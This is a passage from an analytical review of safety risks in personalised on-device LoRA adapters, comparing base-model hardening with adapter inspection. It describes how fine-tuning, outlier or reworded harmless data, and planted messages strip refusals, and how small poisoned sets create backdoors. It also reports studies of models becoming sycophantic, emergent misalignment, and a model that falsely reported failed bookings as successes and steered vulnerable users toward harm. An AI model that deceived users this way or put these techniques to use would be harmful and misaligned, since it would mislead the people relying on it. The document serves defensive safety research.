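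To do this, the attacker needs a bigger model, but the required size grows slowly as the multiplier rises. In a test on a small model, the attacker had to make the model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, and about ten times as large for a multiplier of ten million. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold, which was no real burden for the defender, therefore increased the required size only about two and a half times.

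Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence that works by lengthening harmful training is open to this attack. But their theorems cover only changes that raise curvature without altering the model's behaviour, and RepNoise and TAR both alter it. For its case against the other two ways of slowing training, the paper relies on earlier research rather than a proof. The formula for k also gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a higher value doesn't prove that every attack must be slow. The paper relies on its experiments for that claim.

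The theorems also don't cover how hard it is to find data to teach a model something it never knew, since they concern only how fast training proceeds once the attacker has the data. Every form of hardening has a limit, because an attacker could always discard the weights and train a new model, but that takes vastly more compute than several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The theory doesn't establish how much of that gap a better defence could close.

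The proof matters least for accidents, because nobody rebuilds a model with extra layers by mistake. Rosati and colleagues make the same point, and consider slower training a reasonable way to stop people from removing safeguards unintentionally. The defense would have to slow harmful training without slowing harmless training. They suggest that a defender might do this by raising the curvature only along directions that harmful training follows, but they haven't built such a method. It would have difficulty protecting refusals, because harmless data can also weaken them.

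## Is ordinary personalisation a milder test?

Researchers deliberately caused most of the failures so far. Qi and colleagues reran attacks with new seeds until some worked, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings, and Zloczower and colleagues kept training for longer. A person whose phone trains an adapter overnight does none of this, and the phone maker's software picks the rank, the learning rate and the number of steps. A hardened model that a determined attacker can break might still be good enough for ten million ordinary users.

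That is probably the best reply for someone who wants to leave adapters uninspected. It depends on the assumptions that ordinary data do little damage and that the developer controls the training, and both are only partly true.

### How far harmless data erodes refusals

Qi and a different group of colleagues first demonstrated benign drift in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained two chat models for one pass over the general Alpaca dataset, then had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7B-chat. Safety declined more on some subjects than on others, notably malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

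Newer models have often stayed safer after training on harmless data. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples and then sent each model 100 harmful requests. A three-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82 requests before training and 95 after, while a four-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 100 before and 99 after. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 ordinary examples and scored their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The models scored between 1.00 and 1.13, compared with about 4.6 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful data. *CSULoRA* (2026), which presents a method for keeping LoRA updates safe, added harmful examples to its tests because the effect of harmless data was so "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters".

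Recent models can still become less safe, though. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass of LoRA training over Dolly, another general dataset, brought StrongREJECT harm scores to between 0.20 and 0.30 on three models of 8 to 32 billion weights. The learning rate was fairly high, which may explain much of the difference.

The same experiment is some of the best evidence for hardening against accidents. The researchers also trained versions that they had first pruned by deleting selected weights. After the same harmless training, the pruned versions scored 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15, which is 88, 59 and 32 percent below the unpruned ones. The smallest model, the closest to what a phone can run, benefited most. Hossain and colleagues' result for CRL fits the same pattern, since CRL reduced harm after harmless training but hardly at all under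 attack.

### Harmless records that do more damage

Fine-tuning a model on random harmless text is a poor way to estimate how much the most damaging harmless text would weaken its safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for outliers, which are examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on either 100 outliers or 100 random examples, then tested it with 330 harmful prompts and averaged the results over three runs.

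| Training data | Harm score, Alpaca (1 to 5) | Harm score, Dolly (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole collection | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The whole collection includes the outliers, so diluting them clearly helps, but not always enough. When outliers made up just 1 percent of 2,000 Dolly examples, the trained model was still significantly more harmful than one trained on only random examples.

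Guan and colleagues' first method of finding outliers mostly picked examples with very short answers, and random examples with very short answers also weakened refusals. They attribute this to refusal training acting mainly on the first few words of an answer, which are all that a short answer contains. The damaged models gave curt replies, so they were less useful for doing harm. The finding matters a good deal for personal data, which can also be very short. Geyko and colleagues trained their phone adapters to predict star ratings, which are about as short as an answer can be, and many people's text messages aren't much longer. Nobody seems to have checked whether training adapters like these weakens refusals.

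Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for why some harmless data are dangerous. When a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request is trained to answer it, the model may learn just to answer that kind of question, or it may learn to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful. They tested this with four sets of 100 harmless examples that had the same answers and differed only in how the requests were worded. The model initially refused between 6 and 88 percent of the requests in each set. The higher the initial refusal rate, the higher the model's harm score after training, which ranged from 1.07 to 2.03. A content filter flagged none of the examples in their main dataset of this kind.

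What the model learned generalised little when an obvious cue in a fixed place marked the requests, because the model could learn to ignore the cue. Compliance with harmful requests also rose with the share of such examples. In a set of 1,000, it was 11 percent when a tenth were of this kind and 94 percent when all were, with most of the rise coming after the share passed 70 percent.

Few message histories would come near 70 percent. The risk is greater for an assistant that learns from corrections, because people tend to correct it when it refuses something reasonable. Nearly all the corrections from a nurse who asks about overdoses, or a novelist who writes about murder, might be of this kind. Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down has a similar weakness, since *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that harmless-looking preferences between answers can also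 increase compliance with harmful requests.

### Experiments on individual preferences

The closest published tests to real personalisation involve reward models, which score how much a user would like an answer. A company can use one to choose among answers or to train the assistant. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets, each with a handful of users. To look for side effects, they started from a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers, trained a separate copy for each user, and retested each copy.

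Personalising the reward model to five real people, who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts, barely changed its safety and reasoning scores. The scores fell substantially, by up to 20 percent, on the two synthetic datasets. One of these used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people, and the other used invented characters who disagreed about the style, level of expertise and amount of information in an answer. The invented characters' preferences had nothing to do with safety, yet training on them made the reward model worse at preferring safe answers.

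Personalisation did less damage with real people than with invented ones, but the real people were judging a narrow task on which they mostly agreed, so the model had little to learn about any of them. The datasets were also very large, with 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons each, and a reward model's scores don't show whether an assistant would refuse. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which builds personal reward models, treats the conflict between individual preferences and shared limits as unresolved and suggests adding a shared safety model to filter what the personal one favours.

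Personalisation can weaken refusals even when no weights change. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that keep notes about their users and add them to the prompt. Averaged over ten invented roles, these assistants complied with more harmful requests in most categories than the same models without notes, and detailed notes increased compliance more than abstract ones. Neither hardening the base model against fine-tuning nor inspecting an adapter would prevent this.

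No one appears to have trained adapters on many people's own records, counted the refusals, and published the results. A phone maker would need such results before it could rely on users being harmless.

### What the phone maker can fix in advance

A low learning rate is the simplest safeguard, but it generally makes training less effective. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven ordinary tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate weakened refusals much more on most tasks, but it also generally gave better results on the tasks. A phone maker that wants noticeable personalisation will therefore feel pressure to raise the rate. The starting model matters too. Before any training, Mistral's model complied with 65.5 percent of one set of harmful requests, against 12.75 percent for Llama 3, and training made it considerably worse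 even at the low rate.

Batch size, the number of examples per step, is harder for a phone to adjust because memory is scarce. In the 2023 experiments, smaller batches generally did more damage, and Guan and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power may face greater risks for this reason. When they trained on outliers alone, harm peaked at 10 to 20 examples per step, so training on one record at a time, as the phone does, may not be the worst case.

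Fixing the settings could also rescue some of the defences that failed under longer attacks. VAA and SAM-unlearning try to keep refusals intact for any change to the weights up to a certain size. If the phone uses plain gradient descent and clips each gradient to a length of at most G, then after T steps at learning rate η the weights have moved by at most

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ ηGT

If each step moves the weights by at most ηG = 0.01, a phone maker that stopped after a hundred steps would know they had moved by at most 1. But Geyko and colleagues' run on 405 reviews took 1,215 steps, which could in principle move the weights by about 12. The phone maker would have to shrink the steps, stop early, or harden a much larger region. It would also need the defence to work throughout that region, which no experiment has shown.

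### Safeguards inside the training routine

Phone software can also protect the model's refusals while it trains the adapter, without anyone inspecting the result. The obvious method is to mix refusal examples into the user's data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 percent to about 20 to 22 percent, still far above the original 5.5 percent. Adding more than 500 examples didn't help further.

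The developer's choice of safety examples seems to matter more than the number. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples reduced the harm from outliers, but that adding more from BeaverTails could slightly increase it, perhaps because many of its safe answers are neutral replies rather than refusals. Zhang and colleagues also got inconsistent results from random examples, so they chose examples that filled gaps in the model's existing safety training. To find them, they compared the model's activations on its own answer to a harmful request with its activations on a safe answer. The most useful examples were those where the two differed most. When safety examples made up 1 percent of the training data, the average attack success rate on a Llama 3 model was 59.2 percent with random examples and 13.7 percent with examples chosen by their method.

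This would suit a phone well. The choice of examples depends on the shared model, not the user, so the company could choose them once and ship them with the software. One percent of 405 reviews is only four examples, and we don't know whether four would be enough. Adding forty would lengthen training by about a tenth, which would use roughly another 5 percent of the battery on Geyko and colleagues' figures.

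Another family of methods restricts the directions in which the adapter can change the model. Safe LoRA, as *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, takes the update in selected layers and projects it into a subspace associated with safety training. *SaLoRA* (2025) builds the restriction into training. Its designers use about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers to work out which directions in a layer's output matter for safety. If the columns of U are those directions, at right angles to each other and each of length one, the adapted weight matrix is

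W' = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

Multiplying by Uᵀ removes the second term, because Uᵀ(I − UUᵀ) = 0. So for any input x, UᵀW'x = UᵀWx, and the adapter can't change that layer's output along the safety directions. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, so changes elsewhere in the model can still alter the input x or what later layers do with the output.

When Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA on 5,000 harmless examples, both of their models refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, but ordinary LoRA had scored 95 and 99. When 250 of the examples (5 percent) were openly harmful, SaLoRA reduced compliance only from 96 to 84 percent on the Llama model and from 94 to 88 percent on the Qwen model. SaLoRA might therefore fail for a user whose history contains some harmful text, as an ordinary person's easily could.

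A more basic doubt about projection comes from *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, which cites evidence that the updates that affect safety cannot be linearly separated from those that add ability. Wang and colleagues compared weight changes from harmless and harmful training in one type of matrix, using cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. The harmless update had a similarity of 0.11 with one harmful update and 0.29 with another, so blocking everything that resembles harmful training would also block a little of what the user wants the adapter to learn. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts the model's internal representations of refusal instead of its weights, and reports attack success rates close to the original model's and competitive task performance.

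Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and training on safety examples. Li and colleagues tested it over 20 passes on 2,000 film-review examples, 200 of them replaced with harmful ones. Lisa lowered the average share of harmful outputs across three models from about 89 to 78 percent, with no real loss of accuracy. Guan and colleagues likewise found it did little against outliers.

In the last method, *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), the software attaches a ready-made adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests, freezes it, and trains the user's adapter alongside. Because the model already complies, the user's adapter learns less about complying from the user's data. The software then removes the harmful adapter and merges in another that strengthens refusals. Security Vectors, one of the defences in Rosati and colleagues' representation noising paper, works in much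 the same way. After training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate they used, the protected model had a harm score of 0.08, against 0.74 for an undefended one. At the highest rate, its score reached 0.66. These results are more encouraging for a phone maker than for Rosati and colleagues, who were concerned with attackers who can choose the learning rate and leave out the protective adapter. A phone maker can set the rate and make sure the adapter is included, but it would be putting a working harmful adapter on every customer's phone.

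### Who controls the phone

All of these safeguards stop working once the user trains with other software. Tether's framework already lets people train adapters on their own devices, and anyone who extracts the base model can choose their own settings. A phone maker could make its assistant accept only adapters made by its own software. That would protect the official assistant as long as the operating system remained intact, but not a copy of the model running in another program. People who want to remove the model's safeguards can therefore avoid the restrictions that would make personalisation a milder test.

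A phone maker can control the training software, including the learning rate, without controlling the data. A stranger can send the user messages that the phone will later train on, even if the user has done nothing wrong and is running the software as the company intended. Guan and colleagues' outliers and Wang and colleagues' reworded requests both looked harmless, so a filter for harmful text would probably let similar messages through. Mixing in safety examples would still offer some protection, because it doesn't depend on recognising the bad records.

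### Whether a hardened model can still learn

A base model that keeps its refusals is no use for personalisation if it can't learn anything about its user. Rosati and colleagues trained a model defended with RepNoise on five harmless tasks, converting between structured data and text, that the original model did badly. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with a reference answer. They then ran their weakest attack, with 1,000 harmful examples, to see whether the harmless training had damaged the defence.

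| Task | Task score, undefended | Task score, RepNoise | Harm after later attack, undefended | Harm after later attack, RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| E2E NLG | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| DART | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CACAPO | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ConvWeather | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The hardened model learned all five tasks as well as the undefended one, and the training alone didn't make either model more harmful. CACAPO is the exception in the last column. Without any harmless training, the same attack had brought the RepNoise model to only 0.08, so learning this task seems to have weakened the defence. Rosati and colleagues say that more harmless training might undo the defence, and Qi and colleagues later did this with 100 examples.

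Newer defences have passed similar tests. Models protected by Booster and AntiDote learned the harmless part of mixed datasets about as well as undefended models. TAR, however, damaged its model's mathematics and programming before any further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their self-destructing SEAM model on film reviews, news topics, school mathematics and general instructions, and report that it kept its ability to learn.

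SEAM's design gives some reason to expect this. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. A small step of harmless training at learning rate η changes the harmful loss by about

−η(g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions, which makes g_h · g_b negative and the change positive. Harmless training should therefore make harmful answers less likely without affecting general ability.

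However, the user's data may not resemble the harmless data that the designers used. Let g_u be the gradient on one person's records. If g_h and g_b were exactly opposed, any g_u that pointed even slightly in the harmful direction would work against general ability by a corresponding amount. A crime writer's drafts might have this effect. In practice the opposition is only partial, and SEAM's general ability hardly changed when a fifth of the training data was harmful, so a sudden collapse looks unlikely at moderate settings. A slow decline would be harder to notice. Chen and colleagues also found that harmless training left SDD's general ability intact, but they too used ordinary datasets.

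Nobody appears to have tested any hardened model on individual people's records. The existing tests use tasks where training produces a large improvement, such as from 0.19 to 0.83 on ViGGO, while the gain from learning one person's tone is likely to be small and easy to lose. Some personalisation may also conflict with hardening. The nurse who wants fewer needless refusals is training the model to answer where it used to refuse, which is the change a hardened model is meant to resist. If the defence couldn't distinguish her corrections from an attack, her assistant would not improve.

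### Ten thousand adapters

No one knows how often ordinary adapters lose their refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 public models derived from four small base models, but evaluated only 14. The researchers chose these by hand for variety and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. That is a sensible way to test a repair method, but it can't give a rate for all 2,700 models, let alone for private adapters.

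If 1 in 1,000 adapters lost its refusals by accident, 10,000 out of ten million would be affected. If one in a hundred of their users asked something in the next year that the assistant ought to refuse, about 100 people would get an answer they shouldn't have. Some would be curious adults who come to no harm, and others might be teenagers asking about self-harm.

Weekly retraining could spread the fault much more widely. If each new adapter carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of having at least one faulty adapter in a year would be

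1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5.1 percent

or about 507,000 people, most of them for a single week. If the cause lay in the person's own history, the same 10,000 people would have a faulty adapter all year.

Hardening could reduce these numbers. The pruned models had harm scores 32 to 88 percent lower after harmless training. If faults fell in the same proportion, which is only a rough guess, 1,200 to 6,800 faulty adapters would remain. Neither the company nor most of the owners would know which adapters were faulty.

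## Which faults does each remedy cover?

Even if hardening worked perfectly, so that no adapter could strip a base model's refusals or restore knowledge the developer had withheld, an uninspected adapter could still go wrong in other ways. The adapted model might keep every refusal and still tell its user that a terrible plan is a good one. Hardening can miss such faults because the developer has to show the method what to block. RepNoise needs harmful answers paired with safe ones, and TAR needs harmful data for its simulated attacks. Inspectors also work from a list of things to look for, but they can add to it later.

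### Refusals and dangerous knowledge

Hardening targets lost refusals and recovered knowledge, so perfect hardening would prevent both by definition. Inspectors should also find these faults by sending the adapted model harmful requests or asking it about the withheld subject.

Researchers have measured both faults on hardened models many times. Hossain and colleagues measured refusals and O'Brien and colleagues measured biological knowledge, both using LoRA among other methods. None of these measurements used adapters trained on a real person's records.

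Even perfect resistance to fine-tuning would not cover every fault. In 2026 tests, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that people could get hardened models to comply with harmful requests without fine-tuning them, and inspecting adapters would not reveal this either. Hardening can also cause the fault it is meant to prevent. Before anyone had tampered with it, TAR's biosecurity model complied with more harmful requests than the undefended model did.

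### Flattery learned from one person's approval

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Training on approval can strengthen this tendency even if people only slightly prefer agreement. In the usual set-up, training maximises a reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point π₀. The ideal result gives answer y to prompt x a probability of

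π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β sets how hard the training pushes. If agreeing earns Δ more reward than correcting the user, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(βΔ). With Δ = 0.5 and β = 6, the factor is about 20, and a model that used to agree with a false claim 10 percent of the time would agree 69 percent of the time.

The size of Δ depends a lot on who gives the approval. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, with ties making up the rest. In another, the gap was only 1.5 points. For moral claims that the graders judged invalid, the gap ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement to 2.3 points against. A company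 that trains on many raters fits its model to something like the average of their preferences, while a personal adapter is fitted to one person's, which could be much more extreme.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most worrying experiment. The researchers repeatedly trained an eight-billion-weight Llama chat model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Some of these users wanted to take drugs or steal and approved of answers that encouraged them, and within a few rounds the model was giving such answers. In another setting, it learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. When only 2 percent of the users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else proper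 advice.

Language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would give such feedback. All the users also shared one model. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues say they would expect separate adapters for each user to make the effects worse, but they didn't test this. Their expectation seems plausible, since an adapter trained only on a person who rewards bad advice gets no feedback from other users to counteract it.

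That might also make the fault easier to find. A shared model may show the fault only when certain cues about the user are present, while an adapter for one person is less likely to depend on such cues. Standard tests are not enough, however. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. An inspector would need conversations like the ones the adapter learned from. A check run on the phone could take these from the user's own history, but another language model would still have to judge the answers. In Williams and colleagues' tests, such judges recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering.

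A hardened base model probably wouldn't prevent flattery. Sondej and colleagues include flattery among the habits that RepSelect suppresses, so a developer can target it. But agreeing with a user is often correct, and blocking all agreement would ruin the assistant. The developer would have to block agreement only where the user is wrong, and nobody appears to have tested a model hardened in this way against training on one user's approval.

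Notes about the user in the prompt can also cause flattery, as well as compliance with harmful requests, and neither remedy covers them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. By comparison, training a three-billion-weight model to score well with a judge that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy left agreement 2.95 points higher than training it with a judge that played those values down. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found no significant increase for eight of nine models, but it used exam questions with definite answers, which may give models less opportunity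 to flatter.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model behave badly on subjects that the training never touched, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without telling the user. The trained model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

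*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a security course, which suggests that the model had learned something about the intent behind the code.

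Training on insecure code doesn't make most models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for 12 open models. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment completely and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

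This is reassuring for phones, which run much smaller models, but other training data do affect small models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained LoRA adapters for models of 6.9 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, and found emergent misalignment every time.

Training data don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time after training on the mildest errors and more than 60 percent of the time after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. The trained model wrote wrong answers but still gave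 the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

They then taught the model one false fact at a time, using recent news events. Misalignment was greatest where an internal measure of truthfulness still scored the real outcome higher than the false one. For 11 of 12 facts, describing a world in which the false outcome had happened did less damage than instructing the model to assert it. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2 percent and 1.2 percent of any false-fact dataset, though both caught 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

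A person's history may well contain things the base model rates as false, such as conspiracy theories and long-running jokes. If an assistant learns to affirm them because its user approves, that flattery could lead to broader misbehaviour. This is speculative, since the researchers built whole datasets around falsehoods, whereas real histories would contain them only occasionally.

### When the misbehaviour needs a cue

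Diluting bad data with ordinary data can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, 22.3 percent were misaligned with a mixture that was only 20 percent insecure code.

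They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When one-fifth of the recipes were poisoned, 8.7 percent of GPT-4o's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip. The control with the security course was weaker than it had seemed, because another model trained on that data did misbehave when the prompt contained similar cues.

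These results matter for inspection because personal histories mix different kinds of behavior. If somebody is cruel in one group chat and kind everywhere else, an adapter trained on all their messages could pass a general test but fail in conversations that resemble that chat. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that prompts the original model represented as closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An inspector should therefore write test questions that resemble the user's records, which is another reason to run the check on the phone.

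Researchers disagree about how stable the effect is. Nadaf found that four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in a model's activations. Blocking those directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Li, Dai and colleagues found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between models trained on different data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. It reports that a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, had reported that small amounts of harmless data reverse the effect. But Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved on coding cues after 10,000 harmless examples.

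### What hardening and inspection do about it

A perfectly hardened base model might prevent emergent misalignment caused by training on openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, if the developer had included similar examples when hardening it. There is no obvious reason to expect it to resist training on bad arithmetic.

Nobody seems to have tested RepNoise, TAR or similar methods for this. In the closest experiment, Tice and colleagues instead changed the pretraining data. For one model, they added synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the data. This reduced how often the model chose the misaligned action in test scenarios from 45 to 9 percent, and the benefit lasted through a long period of harmless fine-tuning. But after narrow training on harmful advice, this model became broadly misaligned too, and no version of the pretraining data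 gave consistently better protection than the others.

Defences that act during training look more promising. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five. The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary examples that an aligned model predicts much better or worse than a misaligned one. Like other safeguards in a phone maker's training software, this would not cover adapters made elsewhere.

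Inspection has had some measured success here. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven directions in the activations of four models during LoRA training. Harmless training could also cause large shifts, but the pattern across all seven directions still separated dangerous runs from harmless ones. The monitor may need recalibrating for new training settings. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a harder case, in which half of the models' training was ordinary chat and the models mostly behaved normally outside the narrow subject. A language model that interprets activations helped an auditor about as much as Minder and colleagues' method did.

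### Hidden triggers

A personal adapter that a phone trains on its owner's records is unlikely to contain a deliberate backdoor. The risk is much greater if people download adapters made by strangers, for instance to give their assistant a new skill or a celebrity's manner.

A backdoor takes little poisoned data to create. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters to sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. With 25 poisoned examples, 4.2 percent of the total, an adapter labeled every attack containing the trigger as harmless, while its accuracy on normal prompts stayed at about 95 percent. On a larger model, 15 examples were enough. Lower rank gave some protection. At rank 8, which Geyko and colleagues used on the iPhone, the backdoor worked only 53 percent of the time with the same 25 examples.

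Hardening probably wouldn't prevent this backdoor, because the poisoned examples teach the adapter to label certain prompts as harmless and contain no harmful answers for the defence to resist. It is more likely to work against triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, such as the first attack in *LoRA-Patch* (2026), because perfect hardening would block the compliance. But nobody seems to have measured this with realistic poisoning. Hossain and colleagues included trigger-based training in their tests of hardened models, but used only harmful examples instead of hiding a few among ordinary ones.

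Checks like those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues work well on familiar kinds of backdoor, but triggers can also arise by accident. The fish recipes produced a trigger without anyone choosing a trigger phrase. Williams and colleagues also point out that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a backdoor that responds to one user's profile.

| Fault | Would a hardened base model prevent it? | Would inspection find it? | What have researchers measured? |
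|---|---|---|---|
| Lost refusals | Yes, if hardening worked | Yes, with a short test | Both remedies, but not on real people's adapters |
| Recovered dangerous knowledge | Yes, if hardening worked | Yes, with questions on the subject | Hardening, mostly under deliberate attack |
| Flattery | Probably not | Perhaps, with conversations like the user's own | Standard tests, which often missed it; not hardening |
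| Emergent misalignment | Perhaps, if the training data are openly harmful | Often, but a cue can hide it | Several forms of inspection; only a loose equivalent of hardening |
| Hidden triggers | Only if the triggered behaviour is on the developer's list | Often, for familiar kinds | Inspection in many studies; hardening only with openly harmful data |

### The reply from the hardening side

Supporters of hardening can accept all of this and still argue that the gravest harms are the ones a developer can name. Help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, while a flattering assistant usually harms one person at a time. Hossain and colleagues note that leading AI companies have warned their models may be approaching dangerous levels of capability, and that open-weight models are only months behind. Hardening against a short list of catastrophes would be worth having even if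 it did nothing about flattery.

This is a good reason to harden a model, and particularly to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long LoRA attacks. It is less relevant to ordinary personal adapters, which were never likely to teach a model how to make a pathogen. An adapter is much more likely to learn from the approval of a lonely or impulsive user. "Milder" is relative, since the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment encouraged some simulated users to take drugs.
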